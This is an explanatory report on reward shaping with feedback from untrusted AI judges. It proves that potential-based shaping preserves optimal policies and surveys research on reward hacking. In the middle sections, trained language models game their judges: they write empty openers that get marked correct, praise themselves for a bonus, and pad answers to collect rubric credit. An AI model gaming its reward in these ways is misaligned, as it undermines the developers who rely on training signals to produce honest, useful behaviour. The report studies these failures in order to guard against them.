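# Using feedback from untrusted AI judges to speed up learning without changing what is optimal

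## Why limit what an AI judge's feedback can do?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The rewards that people trust most tend to be rare, such as those given when a robot finishes its task or a program passes its tests. Developers can now add a second source of feedback, an AI model that scores the agent's states, steps or answers during training. This report calls such a model a judge. It produces far more feedback than the trusted reward does, but some of it is wrong.

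Can a judge's feedback change how fast an agent learns without changing which behaviour is optimal? In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one family of added rewards, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually write the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, a reward R for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now, and with γ = 1 it is worth the same. The trusted reward is the R that defines the task.

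A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by estimating Q-values. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, and Q*(s, a) is the highest such value any policy achieves. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the largest Q*. Because only the comparison between actions in the same state matters, two tasks can have very different Q* values and still have the same optimal policies, and the invariance proofs rely on this fact.

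### Why rare rewards make learning slow

Suppose the trusted reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that all unsuccessful runs then have the same total reward. The agent therefore has nothing to guide its search until it first reaches the goal by luck. Even after a success, it has to work out which of its many actions helped.

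Long tasks make this much worse. An agent that gets each of 20 necessary steps right half the time, independently, completes about one run in a million, and it receives the same zero whether it failed at step 2 or at step 20. For language models, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) finds that the number of runs needed to reach a given pass rate grows exponentially with the length of the task. *T1* (2026) reports that, for agents working in a computer terminal, complete successes were too rare to teach the model much, and the reward could not reflect partial progress. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that one pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. A long chain of reasoning can exceed 10,000 tokens (word fragments), which leaves less than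 0.0001 bits per token.

A dog that gets a treat only for fetching the slippers may never get one. In a teaching example from *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), the trainer therefore rewards the dog first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Reinforcement learning borrowed the term "shaping" from animal training. A shaping reward F is an extra reward, usually for progress, that the designer adds to the trusted reward during training.

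Sometimes ordinary code can measure progress. *T1* describes a reward that counts how many of a task's individual checks the agent satisfies, but not every collection of tasks has a rich enough set of checks for this. A language model can instead read the work and award partial credit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used an LLM judge this way in its mathematics experiments, giving credit for reaching any of five key parts of the reference solution. However, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards alone can suffice even for long interactive tasks, provided the training procedure deals with the other causes of stalled learning. That weakens the case for a judge somewhat, though an agent that never succeeds still can't learn from outcome rewards alone.

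### How an added reward can change the task

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known accident with shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it gained reward while riding towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

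Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a short corridor in which the agent can step left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the last step into the goal at the right-hand end, which gives 100. Rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every step to the right except the last.

| Move | Trusted reward | Added reward | Total |
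|---|---|---|---|
| One step right | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| One step left | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Right, then left | −2 | +3 | +1 |

Under the trusted reward, the agent loses 2 points each time it steps back and forth. With the bonus, it gains 1 point each time, and it can repeat this without limit. After 100 repetitions it has earned as much as it would for reaching the goal, and another repetition is always better than stopping, so the best plan is to never reach the goal.

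Discounting can hide this problem. From three steps short of the goal, with γ = 0.99, stepping back and forth forever is worth about 51 and walking to the goal about 102, so the bonus does not harm the optimal policy there. With γ = 0.999, the values are about 501 and 104, so stepping back and forth is worth more than reaching the goal. A designer can try to keep the bonus small enough to prevent this, but how small depends on the discount, the layout and the size of the final reward.

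The advice in the corridor is correct, since the agent should go right and the designer rewards only moves to the right. A more accurate adviser would not have helped, because the problem is how the rewards add up over a whole run. In Parr's second example, which has the same structure, a robot footballer that earns a bonus for touching the ball may "vibrate" against it forever and never shoot.

### What happens when AI models supply the reward

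Language models can now write the bonuses themselves. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward functions for 13 simulated tasks, nine in grid worlds and four with simulated bodies such as robot arms. They then trained agents with these functions, usually ten times per task with different random seeds. The table gives average success rates at the end of training for four of the grid worlds. "Revised" means that the language model was given diagnostics from short trial runs and could rewrite its function up to three times.

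| Task | Sparse reward only | AI-written, one attempt | AI-written, revised | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The AI-written bonuses helped on average, but the standard deviation across the ten one-attempt results was 47.3 points, with some agents nearly always succeeding and others almost never. Nearly all of that variation came from differences between the bonus functions the language model wrote. When Wang and colleagues held one function fixed and varied only the training seed, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. One of the bad functions gave a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles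 and solved the task about 5% of the time.

The drops in LavaGap and FourRooms are harder to interpret, because a lower success rate after 3,000 episodes could mean that the bonus changed which policy is optimal or only that it slowed learning. Human-written bonuses also did badly in FourRooms, so AI authorship is not the only problem. Stronger models also do better. With fuller instructions, Claude Opus 5 averaged 91.1% on DoorKey-8×8 and 84.2% on KeyCorridor on the first attempt. But none of these bonus functions is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

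A second experiment shows more directly what a flawed bonus does to a language model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used one LLM judge's score as their reference for quality and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Trained without the bonus, the model scored 47.4 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Trained with the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, below its 42.8 before training. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward without doing what it was meant to reward. In two of the eight settings the model never found the bonus, probably because it so rarely produced the feature by chance.

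In many other training runs, the judge's score is the entire reward. These runs show how judges hold up when a model optimizes against them, though they don't show what happens when a trusted reward is also present. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they discovered a flaw in their judge when one of their own runs collapsed. The judge compared each answer with a reference solution. The model in training ended up writing only openers such as "Thought process:", fewer than 30 tokens long, and the judge kept marking them correct. Zhao and colleagues fixed this particular flaw by training new judges on 20,000 empty openers labelled as wrong.

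Picking an accurate judge may not prevent such trouble. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model in 36 runs against seven judges. They measured the accuracy of six judges on the model's ordinary answers and found it was between 93% and 99%, yet the model exploited its judge in 12 of the runs. In one pair of related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in a single run. Multiplying how often the model produced a given empty pattern by how often the judge accepted it predicted which loophole the model would exploit first. One judge accepted almost none of the patterns, and the model never exploited it. The small model almost never produced these patterns by itself, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in an earlier stage of training. Control runs without planting showed no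 exploitation.

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same question, so when few answers earn any reward, accepting a fake answer changes the model about 2.6 times as much as it does on easy problems. This is awkward because developers most want a judge for problems with few successes.

A judge's error rate can also rise during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, to check medical answers against lists of criteria. At each checkpoint, three stronger models reviewed the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. They unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

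A judge can mislead even when it scores each criterion correctly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on the weighted sum of such criteria raised its score for covering them from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by physicians to test whether the answer gets the decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers had become four times as long and often buried the urgent advice. Much of the problem came from adding up the criteria individually. When the same criteria counted only in groups that had to be met together, the model recovered a third of the loss. In the corridor example, correct rewards also add up to the wrong task.

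### What it means to confine a judge

Better judges make these failures rarer. A different approach is to limit what any judge's output can do, however bad the judge. Call a use of feedback *confined* if, whatever the judge outputs, the optimal policies in training are exactly the optimal policies under the trusted reward. In symbols, let M be the MDP with the trusted reward alone, let M_J be the problem the agent faces once it also receives feedback from judge J, and let Opt(·) be the set of optimal policies. Confinement requires

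Opt(M_J) = Opt(M) for every possible judge J.

The equation alone defines policy invariance. Confinement is a stronger requirement because the equation must hold for every possible judge. In the corridor, if the bonus for a step to the right is b, a step right and a step back earn b − 2 together. A bonus of 1 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but a bonus of 3 changes it because the agent gains reward each time it steps right and back. A scheme that lets the judge choose b is therefore not confined, even if the current judge happens to choose 1. Such a scheme is safe only if we know something about the judge, and confinement is meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

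Confinement does not guarantee faster learning. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) lists three properties of an ideal method: it accepts advice in any form, keeps the optimal policy unchanged, and speeds up learning when the advice is good. Confinement requires the second property to hold for every judge. An agent that ignores its judge meets this requirement but gains nothing from the judge. A confined method with a terrible judge can do worse than one with no judge, because the agent may spend a long time exploring in the wrong places.

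Confining the judge's feedback also doesn't fix flaws in the trusted reward. If the reward comes from a test suite that passes broken code, the policies that exploit this flaw were optimal before the judge was added and remain optimal afterwards. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, and real training stops before reaching one. A misleading judge can therefore still make the agent more likely to have a poor policy when training stops.

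## Which added rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged?

The bonus in the corridor failed because the agent kept its 3 extra points after stepping back. Klassen fixes this by numbering the five positions 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9 from left to right. For each move, the agent now gets the trusted reward plus the number of its new position minus the number of its old one. A step right still earns 3 extra points unless it reaches the goal, but a step left loses 3. Stepping right and then left totals −2, as under the trusted reward. The agent collects the same 9 extra points on every route from the left-hand end to the goal, with or without detours.

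These numbers are potentials. Parr's intuition for tasks without discounting is that the added reward should sum to zero around every loop, so that the agent can't gain extra reward by going in circles. Differences between potentials always sum to zero around a loop, because the agent ends at the same potential where it began.

### The theorem

Let Φ be a function that attaches a number Φ(s) to every state s. An added reward F is potential-based if

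F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every move from a state s to a next state s' by an action a. Let M be the task with the trusted reward R, and let M' be the same task with the reward R + F. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem is that every optimal policy in M' is optimal in M, and vice versa.

The theorem holds whether the values of Φ come from an expert, a random number generator or a judge built to mislead. The standard version puts only mild conditions on the task, which must have finitely many states and a discount factor γ below 1. If γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state that gives no further reward, and the potential there must be zero. The corridor meets this last condition once we subtract 9 from all five potentials, which leaves the differences between them unchanged.

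The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

### A proof from the Bellman equation

The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max over a' of Q*(s', a') ],

where E averages over the next states that the action can lead to. The equation describes the best return from an action as the reward for the first step plus the discounted best return from wherever the agent lands. Klassen proves the theorem by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding γΦ(s') inside the brackets and taking it away again:

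Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of ( Q*(s', a') − Φ(s') ) ].

The last Φ(s') can move inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a'. The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are exactly the added reward F. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γ max over a' of Q̂(s', a') ].

This is the Bellman equation of the training task M'. For a finite task with γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal Q-function of M':

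Q*'(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The potential shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount. This leaves the ranking of those actions unchanged, including any ties, so M and M' have the same optimal policies.

### A proof by adding up the rewards

One can also follow a single run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over T steps, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

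Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to physics, where the energy needed to move through certain force fields depends on the endpoints and not on the path between them.

As the run gets longer, γ^T shrinks to zero, and it takes the last term with it. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π under the trusted reward and J'(π) its expected return in training, then

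J'(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀).

When the starting state is random, Φ(s₀) is replaced by its average over the possible starting states. The agent doesn't choose where it starts in either case, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

The last term is guaranteed to vanish if the potentials are bounded, meaning that they all lie between two fixed numbers. Potentials are always bounded when there are finitely many states, but may not be when there are infinitely many. Suppose the states are the integers, and the agent starts at 0 and can walk right forever or left forever. Set Φ(n) = γ^(−n) for n ≥ 0 and Φ(n) = 0 for n < 0. Every step to the right then earns an added reward of 0, while the first step to the left earns −1, so the added reward favours going right even though it has the required form. A judge that scores states on a fixed scale can't cause this problem. In *Policy-Invariant Reward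 Shaping from LLM Feedback*, for example, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) ask a language model for a progress score between 0 and 1 and clamp its answer to that range.

### Near-optimal policies

Both proofs also show that potential-based shaping preserves how far each policy falls short of the optimum, which the theorem doesn't state. Shaping lowers V^π(s), the expected return of policy π from state s, by Φ(s) for every policy. It lowers the best achievable return V*(s) by the same amount, so V*(s) − V^π(s) stays the same. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum in training therefore also falls 0.05 short under the trusted reward, as both Klassen and *Reward Shaping* point out.

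Confinement, as defined earlier, requires only that the best policies stay best. Potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking of all other policies and the differences in value between them. This is useful because training usually stops before it reaches an optimal policy.

*Reward Shaping* proves the same identities for tasks with a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last step. If the values at step t + 1 are all shifted by the potential at that step, applying the Bellman equation once shows that the same is true at step t.

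### Three states by hand

Hounwanou and colleagues check the theorem on a task small enough to solve by hand. It has a starting state s₀, a middle state s₁ and an end state s₂, with γ = 0.9. (The subscripts label states, not time steps.) The action "forward" moves the agent from s₀ to s₁ with a reward of 0, and from s₁ to s₂ with a reward of 1. The action "stay" gives a reward of −0.1 and puts the agent in s₀ from either s₀ or s₁.

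Going forward twice gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Always staying gives a reward of −0.1 per step, for a return of −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. An agent that goes forward in s₀ but stays in s₁ keeps returning to the start. Its return x satisfies x = 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0.9x), so x = −0.09 / 0.19, or about −0.474.

Suppose a very bad judge gives the states potentials of 10, −20 and 0, rating the starting state high and the necessary middle state very low. The added reward for the first step forward is 0.9 × (−20) − 10 = −28. A good judge might supply the true optimal values of 0.9, 1 and 0. The next table gives the total reward for each move.

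| Move | Trusted reward | Bad judge, Φ = (10, −20, 0) | Good judge, Φ = (0.9, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from s₀ | 0 | −28 | 0 |
| Stay in s₀ | −0.1 | −1.1 | −0.19 |
| Forward from s₁ | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| Stay in s₁ | −0.1 | 28.9 | −0.29 |

With the bad judge, "stay" has the higher immediate reward in both states, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose wrongly each time. But the ranking by total return over a whole run doesn't change. For example, going forward twice returns −28 + 0.9 × 21 = −9.1, which is 10 less than before. The last column of the next table shows what happens if the designer instead gives the agent the bad judge's scores directly, so it receives 10 whenever it enters s₀ and loses 20 whenever it enters s₁.

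| Policy, starting in s₀ | Trusted return | Bad judge as potential | Good judge as potential | Bad judge's scores paid directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, then forward | 0.9 | −9.1 | 0 | −19.1 |
| Forward, then stay | −0.474 | −10.474 | −1.374 | −58.4 |
| Always stay | −1 | −11 | −1.9 | 99 |

Using the same bad scores as potentials leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but adding them directly to the reward makes staying at the start forever the best policy by a wide margin.

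Hounwanou and colleagues tried four sets of scores, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task's main reward, and the optimal policy stayed the same each time. (The end state had a non-zero score in some sets, so returns in those sets don't all shift by exactly Φ(s₀).) These results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well a learner would do with these scores. They switched shaping off in their one larger experiment because it would have needed about two language-model calls per step.

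Ideally, a potential should estimate V*, as the good judge's column shows. When Φ equals V*, correct moves earn 0 and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward, so the agent can act perfectly by looking one step ahead. Good starting Q-values would help it similarly. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved an exact correspondence between shaping rewards with a potential and setting the starting Q-values.

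### Why no other added reward is safe everywhere

Ng, Harada and Russell showed that, unless the designer knows more about the task, only potential-based rewards are guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged. For any other added reward, there is some MDP in which it makes the agent prefer a suboptimal policy.

For example, suppose an agent in state A can move to B or C, which both lead to the end. The judge slightly prefers B, so it adds a reward of 0.2 for moving from A to B and nothing for any other move. No potential Φ produces these rewards. The end state has potential 0, so the zero rewards for moving from B and C to the end force Φ(B) and Φ(C) to be 0 as well. Both moves out of A would then need the same added reward, −Φ(A), but one gets 0.2 and the other 0. Now suppose the trusted reward is 0.1 for moving from A to C and 0 otherwise. Moving to C is optimal under the trusted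 reward, but moving to B is optimal in training because its total reward is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for C.

Shrinking the bonus doesn't remove the problem, because a bonus of 0.002 would do the same damage in a task where the trusted rewards differ by 0.001. Adding a penalty of 0.2/γ for moving from B to the end would make the bonus safe. After discounting, the penalty exactly cancels the bonus for reaching B, and the two together are potential-based, with Φ(B) = 0.2/γ. A judge can still give early encouragement under this rule, but a later penalty cancels it.

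For any added reward F, suppose the trusted reward is R = −F/2. The training reward is then R + F = F/2, the negative of the trusted reward. If some policies collect more of F than others, those that collect the most are the best in training and the worst under the trusted reward. F can therefore leave the optimal policies unchanged in every task only if all policies collect the same expected total of F, whatever the environment. Jenner and colleagues reach this condition more simply by setting R = 0, which makes every policy optimal before F is added.

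The second step shows that only potentials meet this condition. If it holds in every environment, then all endless runs from a given state s must collect the same discounted total of F. Otherwise one could build an environment in which the agent chooses between a run with a high total and one with a low total. Call the common total G(s). Splitting off the first move of a run gives

G(s) = F(s, a, s') + γG(s').

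Setting Φ(s) = −G(s) and rearranging gives F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so F was potential-based all along.

Adding F = R leaves the optimal policies unchanged because it only doubles the trusted reward, yet this F is generally not potential-based. This does not contradict the converse, which concerns an F that must be safe whatever the trusted reward turns out to be. F = R is safe only for the particular R it copies, and it gives the agent no new information.

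### Partial knowledge of the environment

Ng, Harada and Russell's converse allows for an environment in which the agent can move from any state to any other. Designers usually know that some moves are impossible. In a grid world, for example, the agent can't jump across the map. Such knowledge could conceivably make other bonuses safe.

Jenner and colleagues show that knowing which moves are possible mostly doesn't allow other added rewards. They suppose the designer has a list of possible moves and knows that moves off the list never happen, but knows nothing about the probabilities of the rest. Whenever a state can lead to two different next states, the list must include two different actions, one that may lead to the first and another that may lead to the second, so that for all the designer knows, the agent may be able to choose between them. Under this condition, bounded potential-based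 shaping is still the only added reward that preserves the optimal policies in every environment that fits the list. They have in mind cases such as a grid world whose walls and slippery squares are unknown.

The proof takes two runs from the same state and picks transition probabilities that let the agent follow either one reliably. This could fail if both runs used the same action in the same state but reached different next states. The condition supplies an alternative action for such cases. Swapping the action can't change the run's total F, because a safe F can't depend on the action. If F gave more reward for reaching s' by one action than by another, it would wrongly favor that action in any environment where both lead to s' and the trusted reward doesn't distinguish them.

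Knowing something about the task can make other added rewards safe. For example, if the agent has only one action in every state, there is only one policy, so no bonus can change which is best. Jenner and colleagues leave open how far their condition can be weakened before such exceptions appear in more interesting tasks.

They also give a test for whether a reward is potential-based that doesn't require finding Φ. The test compares the discounted totals of F along two different two-step routes with the same start and finish. For a potential-based reward, the totals always match. In the earlier example, the total is 0.2 from A through B to the end and 0 through C, so the bonus fails. Conversely, if the totals match for every such pair of routes, the reward is potential-based, provided that any two moves out of a state can be followed by moves to some common state. This condition holds on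 any map where the agent can undo every move, since both routes can return to where they began. The test could reveal a flawed bonus in finished reward code, although checking every pair of routes is realistic only in small tasks.

### When the environment is fully known

The converse concerns rewards that must leave the optimal policies unchanged in many environments at once. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find that a much larger set of changes is harmless in a single known environment.

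Some of these changes only move reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose an action leads to a left-hand room or a right-hand room with equal probability. Adding 5 points for the left-hand room and subtracting 5 for the right-hand one doesn't change the action's expected reward. Skalse and colleagues call this S'-redistribution, and it leaves every Q-value unchanged. It can make the rewards more or less noisy, but it gives the agent no information about which action is better.

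The full set of harmless changes is wider still. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the trusted reward R₁ exactly when there is some function Ψ on the states such that

E[ R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') ] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality precisely for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal values. The designer can choose it freely, then set the rewards so that every optimal action achieves the value Ψ(s) and every other action falls short of it. How far the others fall short makes no difference.

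In the three-state task, this allows a penalty of 5 for "stay" in s₁, even though the penalty isn't potential-based. Going forward is already the best action there, so penalizing "stay" leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and Ψ can be the old values 0.9, 1 and 0. The penalty would not be safe if "stay" were the best action in s₁. For example, if the last move into s₂ gave a reward of −2 instead of 1, the best policy would be to go forward and then stay in s₁, for a return of −0.474. The same penalty would cut that return to about −24, making this policy the worst of all.

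Even in the original task, the penalty changes the ranking of the non-optimal policies. "Forward, then stay" now returns about −24 and drops below "always stay", which still returns −1. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a known environment, two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when one can turn into the other through potential-based shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Preserving the whole ranking, rather than just the optimal policies, therefore removes most of the extra freedom in choosing added rewards. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the whole ranking may be worth preserving when an algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, which is usually the case.

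Rewards in the wider set can also stop being neutral when the environment changes. In the example with two rooms, if the agent reaches the left-hand room 60% of the time, the added rewards give the action an extra 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the real transition probabilities differ from the assumed ones, a redistribution that was harmless under the assumed probabilities can give an action any expected reward. This could affect a robot trained in a simulator and then trained further in the real world. Potential-based shaping doesn't have this problem, because neither proof of the theorem uses the transition probabilities.

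### Policies that stay partly random

Some algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, so that the agent keeps exploring. This entropy-regularised training produces a policy that chooses better actions more often without ruling out the others, rather than a strictly optimal one. A possible concern is that large potentials would upset the balance between the reward and the entropy bonus.

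Skalse and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping also leaves the optimal policies unchanged when the agent gets an entropy bonus. In these policies, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is a version of the Q-value that includes the entropy bonus and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Shaping lowers this Q by Φ(s) for every action in the state, by much the same argument as in the first proof. This multiplies every exponential by exp(−βΦ(s)), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1, so the policy stays the same.

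Skalse and colleagues find the same for a simpler random policy that applies this formula to the ordinary optimal Q-values. With β = 10, this policy goes forward from s₀ in the three-state task about 87% of the time. The two optimal Q-values there are 0.9 and 0.71 under the trusted reward and −9.1 and −9.29 with the bad judge. The difference is 0.19 in both cases, so the probability does not change.

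For both kinds of policy, only potential-based shaping and S'-redistribution are harmless changes. Doubling all the rewards is no longer harmless, because it doubles the difference between the Q-values while β stays the same, which would raise the 87% to about 98%. The penalty for staying in s₁ isn't harmless here either, since the size of the gap between good and bad actions now affects how often the agent takes each.

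### What this means for an untrusted judge

The wider set gives the judge more freedom, but its defining condition refers to the actions that are optimal under the trusted reward. To check that a judge's bonus belongs to the set, even a designer who knows the environment would have to know which action is best in every state, and an agent with that information would have nothing left to learn. Checking redistribution is easier because it requires only the transition probabilities, but redistribution gives the agent no guidance.

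The potential-based form needs no such check. The judge returns one number, Φ(s), for each state s, and the training code computes the added reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The proofs hold for any bounded Φ, so nobody has to inspect the numbers or decide whether the judge is honest. Hounwanou and colleagues recommend that anyone using rewards from language models either use this form or explicitly justify why they need a more general one.

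The converse is a worst-case result. It shows that a bonus outside the potential-based form changes the optimum in some MDP, which may well not be the designer's own task. Plenty of ordinary bonuses work, including many of the AI-written ones for DoorKey, so bonuses outside this form are not all dangerous. This is less reassuring when the judge is untrusted, because the designer also has to rule out bonuses that happen to fit the task's weak points. A judge's average accuracy is little help in ruling these out, as shown by Lyu and colleagues' judges, which were over 93% accurate on ordinary answers.

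Capping the total reward a judge can add limits how much success the agent can trade away for it, which may be good enough for some purposes, but it doesn't preserve the optimal policies. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and the judge can add at most 0.5 over a whole run. No failed run can then outscore a successful one, but the agent may still accept a lower chance of success to collect the bonus. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time and earns no bonus has an expected return of 0.99, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always earns the full bonus has an expected return of 1.4.

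## Can every kind of judgement be put into that form?

The potential-based form needs one fixed number for each state, but AI judges often compare two states, rate an action, score a transcript of everything the agent has done so far, or give the same state 0.6 today and 0.7 tomorrow. Researchers have found ways to convert most of these judgements into potentials, though one published method turned out to be wrong.

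The same test applies to every conversion. As in the second proof, when the added rewards are summed along a run from any state, the potentials cancel except for one term. If the agent's next action can change that term, the added reward can change which action is best.

### Comparisons between states

Comparisons between states are easy to convert into scores. If a judge prefers state B to state A and state C to state B, then scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C fit its answers, and so do 0, 5 and 6. Either set leaves what is optimal unchanged, and the choice between them affects only how strongly the added rewards favour each move. Some methods learn such scores from a judge's comparisons of images.

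Now suppose the judge also prefers A to C. Giving the agent 1 point for every preferred move would earn it 3 points per lap for going from A to B to C and back to A, which is the bicycle problem again. Any scores for A, B and C must contradict at least one of the judge's three preferences. Converting the preferences to scores therefore loses the part of the judge's feedback that let the agent gain points by looping.

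### Ratings of actions

A judge can also rate the action itself, for example by giving 1 to "forward" and 0 to "stay". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, allowed for this with potentials that depend on both the state and the action. The added reward becomes

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action the agent takes next. The potentials still cancel along the run, but the term left over is −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is choosing. The Q-values of different actions in the same state therefore no longer shift by the same amount.

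Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that setting potentials directly from advice can penalise the agent for following it. Suppose an expert recommends one action by setting its potential to 1 and all other potentials to 0. Without discounting, taking the recommended action then usually earns an added reward of 0 − 1 = −1.

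The remedy is to add the potential back whenever the agent chooses an action, so that it takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a) rather than the highest learned Q-value. The table shows this for the starting state of the three-state task, with a judge that gives 1 to "forward" there and 0 to everything else. The learned values assume that the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| Action in s₀ | Trusted Q-value | Judge's rating | Q-value learned in training | Learned value plus rating |
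|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stay | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

An agent that compared only the learned values would stay, although the judge correctly recommended going forward. Adding the ratings back restores the trusted values.

The advice works because the agent adds the judge's ratings to its learned values when it chooses an action. At the start of training the learned values are all 0, so the agent prefers the actions with the highest ratings. As it gains experience, the added rewards lower the learned values of highly rated actions until the reduction cancels the ratings. This happens however bad the ratings are. But the agent has to choose actions by comparing Q-values, and it must keep adding the ratings after training, so the finished agent still depends on the judge's ratings or a stored copy of them.

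### Scores that change

Language models can score the same state differently on two occasions, and developers may update a judge while the agent is still learning. Some researchers believed that an agent could not settle on a policy until its potentials had settled. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. Their added reward is

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

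where t is the time when the agent arrived in s and t' is the time when it arrived in s'. The potentials cancel as before, and the return of every run falls by Φ(s₀, t₀), the score of the first state at the start.

Therefore, when the agent leaves a state, the code must subtract the score the judge gave when the agent arrived, even if the judge would now give a different one.

It is easy to break this rule by accident. A programmer might write a function that takes the old and new states, asks the judge to score both, and returns the discounted difference. Every state in the middle of a run then gets two scores. Call them x for the score on arrival and y for the score on departure, with a subscript for the position in the run. The added rewards sum to

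−y₀ + γ(x₁ − y₁) + γ²(x₂ − y₂) + …

If the code stores each score and reuses it, x and y are equal and everything after −y₀ disappears.

If the code instead requests each score twice, and each answer has independent noise that averages zero, the leftover terms also average zero, so no policy gains from them on average. But they make the returns much noisier. With γ = 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.1 per score, the total of the leftover terms over a long run has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the whole reward for success in many tasks. When the code reuses the scores, only the noise in the first one remains, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

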